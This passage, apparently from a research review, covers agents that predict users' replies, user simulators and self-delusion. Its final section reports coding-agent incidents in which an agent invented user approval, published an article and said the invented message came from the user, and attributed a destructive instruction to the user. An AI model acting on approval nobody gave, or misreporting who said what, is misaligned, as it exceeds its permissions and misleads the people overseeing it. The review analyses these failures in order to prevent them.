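| Loop, task reward and prediction training | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 19.2 ± 0.4 |
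| Full CToM | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 19.1 ± 0.5 |

Full CToM beat ordinary GRPO by 5.5 points in mathematics, 2.1 in coding and 1.2 in writing. If the errors are independent, these gains are about 2.4, 0.5 and 2.0 standard errors, so the coding result could easily be chance. Because all the assistants worked on the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but Zeng and colleagues do not report one. Their standard errors also leave out variation between training runs.

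Removing the prediction training from full CToM lowered the scores to 77.8, 47.0 and 18.0, but the 95% intervals overlap in all three domains. The evidence is somewhat stronger without the effort penalty, where prediction training added 5.0, 6.3 and 1.1 points, about two standard errors in mathematics and writing. Prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons, which is the best reason to think the effect is real. The loop without prediction training was 3.7 points better than ordinary GRPO in mathematics, but about the same in writing and slightly worse in coding.

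Prediction training also reduced the average number of user replies per conversation from 2.78 to 2.57 in coding and from 4.69 to 3.89 in writing, with almost no change in mathematics. These averages exclude conversations with no replies. Without the effort penalty, prediction training instead raised the average in writing from 4.79 to 5.00, the most that the six-turn limit allows.

To measure how well the model predicted replies, Zeng and colleagues used word-level F1. If *W* is the set of distinct words in a reply, then

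F1 = 2|*W*(*û*) ∩ *W*(*u*)| / (|*W*(*û*)| + |*W*(*u*)|).

Suppose the agent predicts "Does that include the change fee?" and the traveller writes "Is the change fee included?". The prediction has six words, the actual reply has five, and they share three, so F1 is 6/11, or 0.55. On a scale of 0 to 100, prediction training raised F1 from 11.9 to 19.7 in mathematics, from 14.0 to 43.8 in coding and from 10.5 to 35.8 in writing. After training without the prediction loss, the scores were only 14.0, 12.8 and 15.8, respectively.

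The rise in coding may partly reflect the model learning the simulator's wording. The simulator is instructed to answer "ok" when the code seems right, so a prediction of "ok" scores 100, while "Looks good, thanks" scores 0 despite having the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies by meaning instead, also rated the predictions from full CToM higher in coding, at 47.1 compared with 30.4 without prediction training, so the model had learned more than the wording.

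It is less clear whether the predictions themselves improve the drafts. In mathematics, revising the draft before the user saw it raised the score more in the model with prediction training than in the model without it. But the model with prediction training had also practised predicting comments from a larger model that could see the correct answer. Such comments identify which step is wrong, whereas GRPO's reward is one number for the whole conversation. The training could therefore have taught the assistant to recognise its mistakes even when it writes no predictions. Switching off the prediction and revision loop in the trained model would show how much the loop still contributes. Zeng and colleagues report neither that test nor the control with a reply from another conversation.

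### Whether the loop works without training

Zeng and colleagues' results do not show whether prompting a model to draft, predict and revise is enough for a developer who cannot train it. Answering that would require comparing the task scores of untrained Qwen3-8B with and without the loop. They ran the untrained model with the loop but report only how well it predicted replies. The untrained model in their table did not use the loop, and every model with task scores for the loop had been trained with reinforcement learning.

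The untrained model may not have used the loop properly. In mathematics, 28% of its pairs of predicted and real replies scored zero because one reply was empty or missing, compared with about 2% later in training. Since an empty prediction counts as satisfied, the model may have sent some first drafts to the user without revising them.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, provide the closest evidence on prompting alone. In one of their prompts, Foresee and Reflect, they instruct the model to work out the user's goal, predict follow-up questions, and decide what to include before it answers. They tested it with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on coding and document tasks from the CollabLLM study, from which Zeng and colleagues also took their tasks. It brought no statistically significant improvement. On a set of mathematics,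 physics and moral reasoning questions, GPT-4o's score went from 83.2 to 83.4 with the prompt, and Llama's went from 71.4 to 71.0.

The prompt did better in simulated counselling and emotional support, where GPT-4o's average ratings rose from about 7.4 to between 7.5 and 7.6 out of 10. When 100 people held such conversations and ranked the replies, they put GPT-4o with this prompt first 29.1% of the time and plain GPT-4o first 21.9% of the time, but the rankings of the GPT-4o versions did not differ significantly.

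This is weak evidence against the loop itself. The Foresee and Reflect prompt has the model anticipate questions before writing, so there is no draft to criticise or revise. Gong and colleagues also used only 100 coding tasks and 100 document tasks, so they could have missed gains as small as CToM's. Still, neither their results nor CToM's give much reason to expect a prompt alone to improve performance on such tasks.

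### The baselines and the simulated user

The ordinary GRPO model was prompted to ask questions before writing a document, but after training it wrote one immediately and ended the conversation, so it never received a reply. Full CToM had almost four exchanges with the user. The 1.2-point difference is therefore between a document written without feedback and one written after several rounds of it. In coding, ordinary GRPO also ended every conversation with its first program. When that program failed a test, the average score stayed at 30.0. CToM could revise its first failing program after hearing from the user, and its average score in such cases rose to 46.2.

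A baseline that kept talking to the user would separate the benefits of real and imagined feedback. The versions of the loop without prediction training come closest to such a baseline because they continued the conversation. Full CToM outperforms them only slightly.

The comparison also does not show how much computation CToM used. Zeng and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO the same per-turn limit on generated text as CToM had for its drafts, predictions and revisions combined, but they counted only visible tokens, which leaves out CToM's hidden text. Every prompt also turned off Qwen3's private reasoning. A model that reasons privately may already check its draft for the problems that a predicted reply would raise.

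The largest doubt concerns the simulated user. CToM used the same simulator to train and test the assistant, as CollabLLM did in its simulated tests, so the assistant may have adapted to that simulator. CToM's rules for when to revise also came from phrases in the simulator's replies. In writing tasks, the simulator is instructed to name the most important fault in any draft it sees. An assistant that predicted these replies accurately would expect a complaint every time and revise until it reached the limit, whether or not the draft needed it.

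In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen assistant against different user simulators, then compared them with the untrained assistant in a study with 283 people. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. The first copy's gains also shrank sharply when they paired it with the fine-tuned simulator.

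Zeng and colleagues' simulator is a role-playing model of the kind that did badly in this study. Training with such a simulator can still work for people, since the CollabLLM assistant was trained with one and did better with real writers. But CToM also relies on its predictions of the user's reply while it is running. If real users object to different things, the assistant may revise its drafts to address objections they don't have. No people took part in the CToM experiments, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

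### When to guess and when to ask

A predicted reply can bring out something the model already has the means to work out, such as the missing change fee. It cannot contain a fact that only the user knows, except by luck. If *z* stands for the user's private information, then

P(*û* | *h*, *d*, *z*) = P(*û* | *h*, *d*),

because the model writes its prediction *û* from the conversation *h* and the draft *d* alone. Two travellers who have sent the same messages will get the same distribution of predicted replies, even if one has a noon meeting and the other has the day free.

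In real conversations, models also have more trouble predicting requests that contain new information. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, had models guess the next change a user would request to a document or piece of code. When the request followed from the conversation, the best model's five guesses included it 57% of the time, compared with 18% when the request contained new information. For example, one user wanted an email about a training session to say that the session could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up earlier in the conversation.

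Zeng and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the assistant should ask when it lacks information that only the user has. In CToM, the model decides whether to ask before it writes a draft or predicts a reply. If the flight agent's predicted traveller then complains about a noon meeting, the loop revises the draft. A sensible revision would mention both flights and ask which suits the traveller, as in the earlier example, but the model could instead drop the 11:40 because of a meeting it made up.

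The trained model chose to ask a question in 32.7% of its decisions on writing tasks, 2.9% on coding tasks and none on mathematics tasks. Zeng and colleagues tried to make it ask more by adding a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, in its choice between asking, drafting and committing. The share of questions rose to 46.1% in writing, 20.6% in coding and 22.1% in mathematics. Scores fell by 0.3 points in writing, 2.1 in coding and 7.0 in mathematics, but only the fall in mathematics is clearly larger than the uncertainty.

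Asking questions helps little in mathematics, because the problem is fully stated and the simulated user may not reveal the answer. Each question also uses one of only four turns. In coding, a draft can replace a question, since the simulated user compares the program with the specification and describes the most important mismatch. A writing request leaves most of the document unspecified, so asking for missing facts is faster than getting them from comments on a long draft.

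However, the bonus rewarded less predictable choices in general, not just questions. In mathematics, it raised the share of commitments from 2.4% to 9.6%. A mathematics conversation ends as soon as the assistant shows the correct answer in the required form, so committing there usually means stopping with a wrong answer. Giving up early probably explains some of the seven-point fall. The experiment shows that making the choice more random lowered the scores, but not that asking more questions did. The bonus also did nothing to improve the questions themselves, whereas Hu and colleagues found large gains from choosing questions that distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

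### Criticising a draft without imagining the user

A model can also revise its own draft without predicting a reply. In Self-Refine, the best-known version, one call writes a draft, a second criticises it, and a third revises it. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the critic accepts the first draft for most questions, so the process ends without a revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot identify information the model lacks. Both of the survey's points apply to CToM, where one model writes both the draft and the predicted reply.

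Self-critique works best when the model has something definite to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.8. Revision made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the logic puzzles, but on up to 13.3% of the other reasoning and knowledge questions.

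In one of their tasks, the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words, so success depends on how the partner understands the clue. Four models did slightly better when they reconsidered their clues, but Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The same model also played the partner, so this does not test how well a model can anticipate a different reader.

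In the flight example, a critic could find the missing fee by checking the draft against the €80 limit and the fare rules, without imagining a traveller. Taking the user's viewpoint may help more with questions that no rule settles, such as whether the message is clear or what the traveller will want to know next. In those cases, the model also has the least evidence about whether a revision is an improvement. Comparing the two approaches would require a version of CToM in which the model writes an ordinary critique instead of predicting the reply, with the same training signal and amount of text, but Zeng and colleagues did not include one.

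### Storing what the user has already said

Predicting a reply uses only the current conversation. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a coding agent access to what the user said in earlier sessions. A second agent stores those sessions, a summary of each, and an overall profile of the user's preferences and working style. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a task, and the second agent updates the profile afterwards. When consulted, it might report that the developer wants small edits and a test for each new function, but it does not write the user's next message.

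The main test gave agents vague versions of real software issues, a GPT-5 simulated user with a particular profile, and a history of 20 sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent resolved 59.7% of issues with the second agent's help and 18.1% without it. The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap exceeds 40 points either way. On another set of vague issues without the user profiles, the second agent's help raised the rate from 51.9% to 63.4%.

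The tests check whether the code works, so matching a developer's taste cannot by itself explain a 40-point gap. The simulated users knew the missing details of each issue, but some would answer only one question or lose patience with a long list. The profile probably helped the agent get those details from the users. Having the old sessions available was not enough, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4% when it had to search them itself.

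Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them. The study had no control group, so it shows that developers found most of the suggestions acceptable, but not that they got more done.

A stored profile can contain facts that the agent could only guess when predicting a reply. If the traveller had told the airline's agent in March that they always need to land before ten, the agent could mention the 7:10 without inventing a meeting. The preference may no longer hold, and it conflicts with the €80 limit, so the agent would still have to ask.

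## How well language models predict what users say

An agent with no record of the user's preferences has to rely on its own guess at what the user will say next. Zeng and colleagues' untrained assistant guessed poorly, but it was a single small model. Other researchers have tested a wider range of models and compared simulated users with people.

### Continuing under the user's marker

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested what 11 open-weight models write in the user's place without being told to predict anything. After each model answered a question, the program added the usual marker for the start of a user's turn, and the model continued the text from there. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the new text reacted to something specific in the conversation, for example by questioning a step or asking for a change.

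Most of the text did not read like a user's reply, and each family of models had its own typical failure. The Qwen3.5 models copied the original question in 78.5% of cases and wrote a fragment or nothing in another 16.6%. The gpt-oss models usually repeated the assistant's answer or continued in the assistant's voice, in 70.2% of cases. GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes, in 43.0% of cases.

The table shows results for five of the eight Qwen3.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always picks the highest-scoring token.

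| Qwen3.5 model | Correct answers | Follow-ups, greedy | Follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Larger models solved more problems but were not consistently better at reacting to the answer. The near-zero rates under greedy decoding exaggerate the weakness, because greedy decoding produces only one continuation. A model that copies the question 30% of the time and otherwise writes one of thousands of different reactions could copy the question every time under greedy decoding.

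A correct answer to an arithmetic problem also gives a user little to react to. A real user might ask about another problem, which the judge would count as a failure. The benchmark contains no human replies, so nobody knows how often people would react. On a set of health conversations, where a follow-up is more natural, Qwen3.5-2B reacted 36.7% of the time even with greedy decoding, compared with 0% on GSM8K.

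To check that the measure responds to the content of the answer, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off roughly the last quarter of each answer. GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on GSM8K rose from 1.0% to 55.0% and gpt-oss-120b's from 0% to 24.2%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at 0%. One text that counted as a follow-up was just "Complete your answer." Some models therefore use the answer when they write the user's turn, but detecting that a sentence stops halfway is much easier than predicting how a user will react to a complete answer.

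The judge agreed with human reviewers on 90.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.726. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another. The judge also accepted some text that no user would write. In one case, gpt-oss-120b continued its private analysis of a chemistry question after the marker for the user's turn, and the judge counted this as a genuine follow-up because the text took up an unresolved point. The gpt-oss rates on science questions, which reached 47% for the 20B model at temperature 1, may therefore be too high.

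Shekkizhar and colleagues raised the rate of follow-ups by training Qwen3.5-2B with the CollabLLM recipe, which rewards only the assistant's side of the conversation. Imitating multi-turn examples raised the rate under greedy decoding from 1.0% to 48.0% on an instruction-following test, but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the follow-up rate only to 10.0%, with GSM8K accuracy at 67.4%. These results don't show whether either version became better at predicting particular users, because a follow-up can be relevant without being what the user would have said.

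### Asking a model for the next message

Continuing the text after a user-turn marker is also a different task from predicting a user's reply on request. A model that has mostly seen new questions at the start of a user's turn may write a new question after the marker, yet give a sensible answer when asked how the user will respond. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not compare the two tasks, so their results apply most directly to scaffolds that open a user's turn and give no further instruction.

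*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on explicit requests. The researchers gave models real conversations with chatbots, a short profile of each user and six worked examples, and had the models write the user's next message. Another model sorted the generated and real messages into six kinds: starting a new task, amending the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting a tone or role, and accepting the answer.

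GPT-4o predicted a message of the same kind as the user's real one 51.2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 50.7% of the time. These results are weak, because new tasks and amendments made up 81.4% of the labelled messages, so always guessing the more common of the two would be right at least 40.7% of the time on similar data. However, a perfect score is impossible because the same user could reasonably reply in several ways.

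When the prompt specified which kind of message to write, GPT-4o wrote that kind 77.3% of the time. Much, but not all, of its difficulty therefore lies in deciding what the user will do. For an agent, the most damaging mistake is to confuse accepting an answer with correcting it, because the agent should stop if the user accepts and revise if the user corrects.

### Models trained to write as users

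A model trained on users' messages might do better than an assistant model playing the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised each user's goal in general terms. The researchers then trained a Llama model that had no assistant training to produce each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to output a special token where the user had stopped writing.

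The table compares it with assistants prompted to play a user. Every measure runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 66.1 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 15.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
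| Stays in the user's role | 38.9 | 80.2 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0 | 88.7 | 94.7 | – |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it answered its own question about 61% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did this much less often, although it is the weaker assistant.

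Naous and colleagues then had each simulator work through 65 mathematics and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They see the lower score as a more realistic estimate, but they had no score from real users on the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added demands that were not part of the task in 43.8% of conversations, and it revealed somewhat less of the necessary information than the other simulators. Both behaviors can make an assistant fail, whether or not the simulated user is realistic.

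A simulator can also sound convincing without predicting what the user says. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate particular people from their earlier messages. A judge model compared each generated message with the real one and rewarded it for passing as the person's own. The researchers capped the reward to discourage text that seemed more human than the real message. Participants in a 360-person test picked the model's chat messages over the real ones 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time.

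On a third set of conversations that it had not trained on, the same model scored only 0.32 out of 1 for how closely its messages matched the content of the real ones, up from 0.18 before the reward training. Two larger models, GPT-5 and the 397B Qwen3.5, wrote messages that seemed barely more human than the untrained 8B model's. Their replies tended to be long and hedged, like an assistant's.

### Simulated customers and real people

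The most direct comparison with people comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customers, but they had 451 people do so in 165 tasks and compared their messages with those of 31 simulators talking to the same agent.

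For each feature of the conversation, such as how often the customer expresses uncertainty, they computed

Dice = 100 · 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human one. If people express uncertainty in 20% of messages and the simulator does so in 10%, the score is 100 × 20/30, or 67. The overall index averages four groups of these features with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates match and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The scores for people come from comparing separate groups of participants.

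| Customer played by | Style | Sharing information | Asking for clarification | Reacting to errors | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators. Simulated customers were generally too polite and too alike, gave all their details at the start, and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale.

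UserLM-8b's low score shows that the benefits of training on real users do not carry over to every setting. The model had learned to improvise from a vague goal, but τ-bench gives the simulated customer detailed instructions with names, dates and conditions. Prompted assistants are probably better at following such instructions.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian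 English, so an agent that relies on simulated replies may serve these speakers worse than other users.

Both studies differ somewhat from an agent's real task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people were paid to play customers and had no money or travel plans at stake, so real customers might be more annoyed. The Dice score also compares averages over many conversations, so a simulator that complains as often as people do, but about the wrong things, can still score 100. An agent revising a message, however, needs to know what a particular user will object to.

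### Assistant-like bias inside the model

Simulated users may be too cooperative because the model slips back into the assistant's role. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this in the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B. They took 720 conversations on varied topics and had the model reflect on each one twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They recorded the hidden state **h** at the first token of each reflection and averaged the differences:

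**v** = (1/|*D*|) · Σ (**h**(*d*, user) − **h**(*d*, assistant)),

where *D* is the set of conversations *d*. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove its topic and leave the difference between the roles. To steer the model, they added this direction to the hidden state at every token in one layer:

**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖.

A larger α steers the model further towards the user's role. With no instruction to act as a user, the model's requests scored 1.51 out of 5 for resembling a real user's in brevity, informality and gradual release of information. Setting α to 0.3 raised the score to 3.76, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. When asked to request help with flat-pack furniture, the model wrote two short sentences if steered towards the user, but described the whole assembly procedure if steered towards the assistant.

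The direction also pointed modestly away from most traits associated with assistants, such as being accommodating or cooperative. These results support the idea that the model represents the two roles differently and that this difference affects how it writes, but they do not show that assistant training created the bias.

Steering the model to be more user-like did not make it much better at predicting users. In one test, the model read real conversations that had ended after eight exchanges and judged at each point whether the user would leave. Steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48.4% to 66.8%. But it identified the right moment in only 4.4% of conversations at both settings, and with strong steering it often predicted that the user would leave after the first exchange.

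Jeong and colleagues also had the model play a struggling mathematics student and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages with | Real students | Unsteered | Steered (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated student almost never misunderstood anything and asked twice as many questions as real students did. Steering corrected the shortage of misunderstandings, but the student then expressed too much doubt, made too many mistakes and still asked too many questions. Steering raised overall similarity to real students only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. A prompt describing the particular student and the length of their messages reached 3.50 without steering. Adding strong steering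 to a description of a student's writing style lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20, so steering towards a generic user can hide what is distinctive about one person.

### Better simulators and better theory-of-mind scores

In a user study, Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning the simulator on real messages led to better help for users. They also compared several ways to improve the simulator, using WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, according to judge models.

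| Simulator used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model, 14B | 55.4% |
| Same, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Same, with real opening messages and varied personas | 61.3% |
| Same, with a newer 32B model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, 14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, 32B | 75.0% |

Real opening messages and personas helped. A larger fine-tuned simulator brought a statistically significant gain, but a larger role-playing model did not. Fine-tuning had the greatest advantage in creative writing and none in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because its tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data. The study with people does not have this problem, but it covered only writing tasks.

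These assistants did not predict replies at run time, so the results do not show that a fine-tuned simulator would improve an agent that does. A simulator used for training needs to expose the assistant to a wide range of behavior, while one used at run time has to predict one particular person's replies.

Theory-of-mind tests are another possible measure of this ability. Most are short stories followed by multiple-choice questions about what a character believes. Gong and colleagues took four techniques that raise scores on such tests, two based on prompts and two on further training, and tried them in conversation. None of the four, including the Foresee and Reflect prompt, brought statistically significant gains on mathematics, science, coding or document tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in physics fell by 6.6 points after fine-tuning on theory-of-mind questions. In counselling, a prompt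 to take the user's perspective improved Llama's ratings, but both kinds of training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

All the goal-oriented tests used a simulated user. People took part only in the counselling and emotional support conversations. If the simulated user readily supplied whatever the assistant needed, anticipating the user's needs would have helped little, and it might have helped more with real users.

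Identifying what someone thinks may also be easier than predicting what they will do. In Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues' *DialToM* (2026), most of 14 models identified a speaker's beliefs, emotions and trust from a conversation at least 80% of the time. The models then had to choose which of four continuations would follow, given only a description of that mental state. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, with the exception of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 83%. Accuracy rose as Yadav and colleagues restored the hidden conversation. An agent normally has the whole conversation, so its predictions should be more accurate than those made from the description alone.

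### Errors that mislead an agent

The harm from a simulator's error depends on how the agent uses the predicted reply. If the simulator predicts equally agreeable replies to every message, the error is harmless in a rollout, but it lets bad drafts through in a loop that stops as soon as the simulated user is satisfied.

Suppose a quarter of travellers would object to the 11:40 flight, but only 5% of the simulator's replies do. If the scaffold samples five replies, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With an accurate simulator, the chance would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Asking the model for an objection instead of a likely reply would avoid this problem, but the model would then produce objections to good drafts too.

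An overly articulate simulated user matters less in a single round of revision. A real traveller might write only "too late", while the simulated one explains that the flight lands after a noon meeting and asks for an earlier flight within €80, which is easier to act on. Over several turns, though, such a user supplies every missing detail even when the agent's messages are vague. A rollout would then overrate a message that leaves the traveller to work out what the agent needs.

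A simulated user may also have information that the real user lacks. The model that writes the traveller's reply may have the fare rules and search results in its context, although the traveller has seen neither. It may then accept "€40 more" without asking about the €35 fee. A scaffold can reduce this risk by making the prediction in a separate context that contains only the messages the traveller can see. On τ-bench, simulated customers give too much information at the start partly because they have written instructions. A simulator at run time has no such instructions, so it may invent details and state them with the same confidence.

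Uniform replies make extra samples less useful. Even if the simulator objects to the 11:40 in a quarter of conversations, five samples from one conversation may all be the same. The chance of seeing at least one objection then stays at 25%, instead of rising to 76% as it would with independent samples. An agent that treats agreement among the five as certainty may skip a question it should have asked the traveller.

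## When the model takes a simulated reply for a real one

Even an accurate prediction of the user's reply does harm if the agent later treats it as something the user said. Suppose the flight agent drafts a message offering the 11:40 flight for €75 and ending "Shall I book it?", and the simulated traveller answers "Yes, book it." If that reply is still in the context when the model chooses its next action, and nothing shows that the model wrote it, the agent may change the ticket before the real traveller has seen the offer.

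There are several ways an agent can end up with approval that nobody gave. One is a leaked rehearsal, in which the scaffold deliberately requests a simulated reply but then fails to remove or label it. For example, CToM places its hidden predictions under the user's marker while the model revises a draft. If it failed to clear them, the invented replies would stay in the conversation.

A model can fabricate a user turn without a simulation step. After asking the traveller a question, it keeps generating, writes an answer in the traveller's voice and acts on it.

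A scaffold can also mislabel a message, for example by putting the user's marker on a sentence from the model's own reasoning or on an automatic notice that a search has finished. The model may then read the marker correctly and still be wrong about who wrote the text.

All of these can appear on screen as a message the user doesn't remember sending. Telling them apart requires the raw session record, which shows what the model generated and what the scaffold added.

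### Why a sampled yes is not evidence

Suppose the agent puts the probability that the traveller approves of the 11:40 at 0.6. A traveller who approves would answer "yes" 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 10% of the time, perhaps after misreading the offer. By Bayes' rule, a real yes raises the probability to

P(approves | yes) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

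Now suppose the model writes the reply itself. If it samples in line with its own beliefs, it writes "yes" with probability 0.58, and it does so whether or not this particular traveller approves. The 0.9 and the 0.1 therefore both become 0.58, which cancels:

(0.6 × 0.58) / (0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.58) = 0.6.

When an agent makes a booking after the user says yes, the booking is unwanted about 7% of the time. That rate rises to 40% when the agent generated the user's yes itself, although the agent is just as confident.

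The mistake can also compound. Once the agent's estimate has risen to 0.93, it would write a second yes with probability 0.84, and counting that as evidence too would raise the estimate to 0.99. Sampled refusals would lower the estimate with as little justification, and over many samples the two errors would balance. But an agent acts on single replies, and a scaffold that keeps redrafting until the simulated user approves will usually end with a yes.

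Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this error, which they call self-delusion, in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and so always opened the box that held it. Without that knowledge, the model then picks a box at random, treats the choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

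Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which causal inference writes as do(*x*). Let θ be something the user knows and the model does not, such as whether the traveller approves. If the user wrote *x*₁ and *x*₃ and the model wrote *x*₂, then

P(θ | *x*₁, do(*x*₂), *x*₃) ∝ P(*x*₃ | θ, *x*₁, *x*₂) · P(*x*₁ | θ) · P(θ).

Ordinary conditioning would include one more factor, P(*x*₂ | θ, *x*₁), which treats the model's own words as evidence about θ. In the flight example, that factor is the 0.9 or 0.1. Without it, the probability stays at 0.6. The model can still learn from *x*₃, the user's real response to what it wrote.

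Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model that imitated an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it favoured the best arm by the end of all three. The three runs illustrate the argument but are too few to show how often the error occurs, and the paper reports no experiments on language models.

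The size of the error depends on how much real information the agent receives. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small when observations reveal most of what is hidden. If the traveller has already written "book the 11:40 if it comes to less than €80", a yes invented by the agent changes almost nothing. The danger is greater when an agent works alone for hours and its own text makes up most of what it reads.

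Training could in principle teach a model to tell simulated replies from real ones. In the scheme Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, an expert then shows what they would have done in the same position, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. The expert has to be available while the model practises. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because they don't include the hidden knowledge the expert acted on. The paper leaves learning from such recordings as an open problem.

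In a chat model, putting a simulated reply under the user's marker removes the label that would show that the model wrote it.

A real yes also gives the agent permission to spend the traveller's money, which it doesn't have just because the traveller is very likely to approve.

### Reports from coding agents

The public evidence that agents make this mistake comes mainly from people who use coding tools. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (January 2026), the developer Gareth Dwyer describes two incidents with Anthropic's coding agent. In one, he asked it to list the five worst typos in a draft article. It listed them, wrote a message saying that they were intentional and asking for the article to go live, and then published the article. When he questioned this, it replied that the message was his.

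In the other incident, the agent was searching for cheap flights and had not covered every route. It asked whether to run the search again, then answered as the user, "That's enough, thanks!" In the same invented reply, the agent wrote that the user would check the missing routes by hand.

In April, Dwyer (2026) followed up with other people's cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One user's agent wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, a processor used for AI work, and attributed the instruction to the user. Another agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

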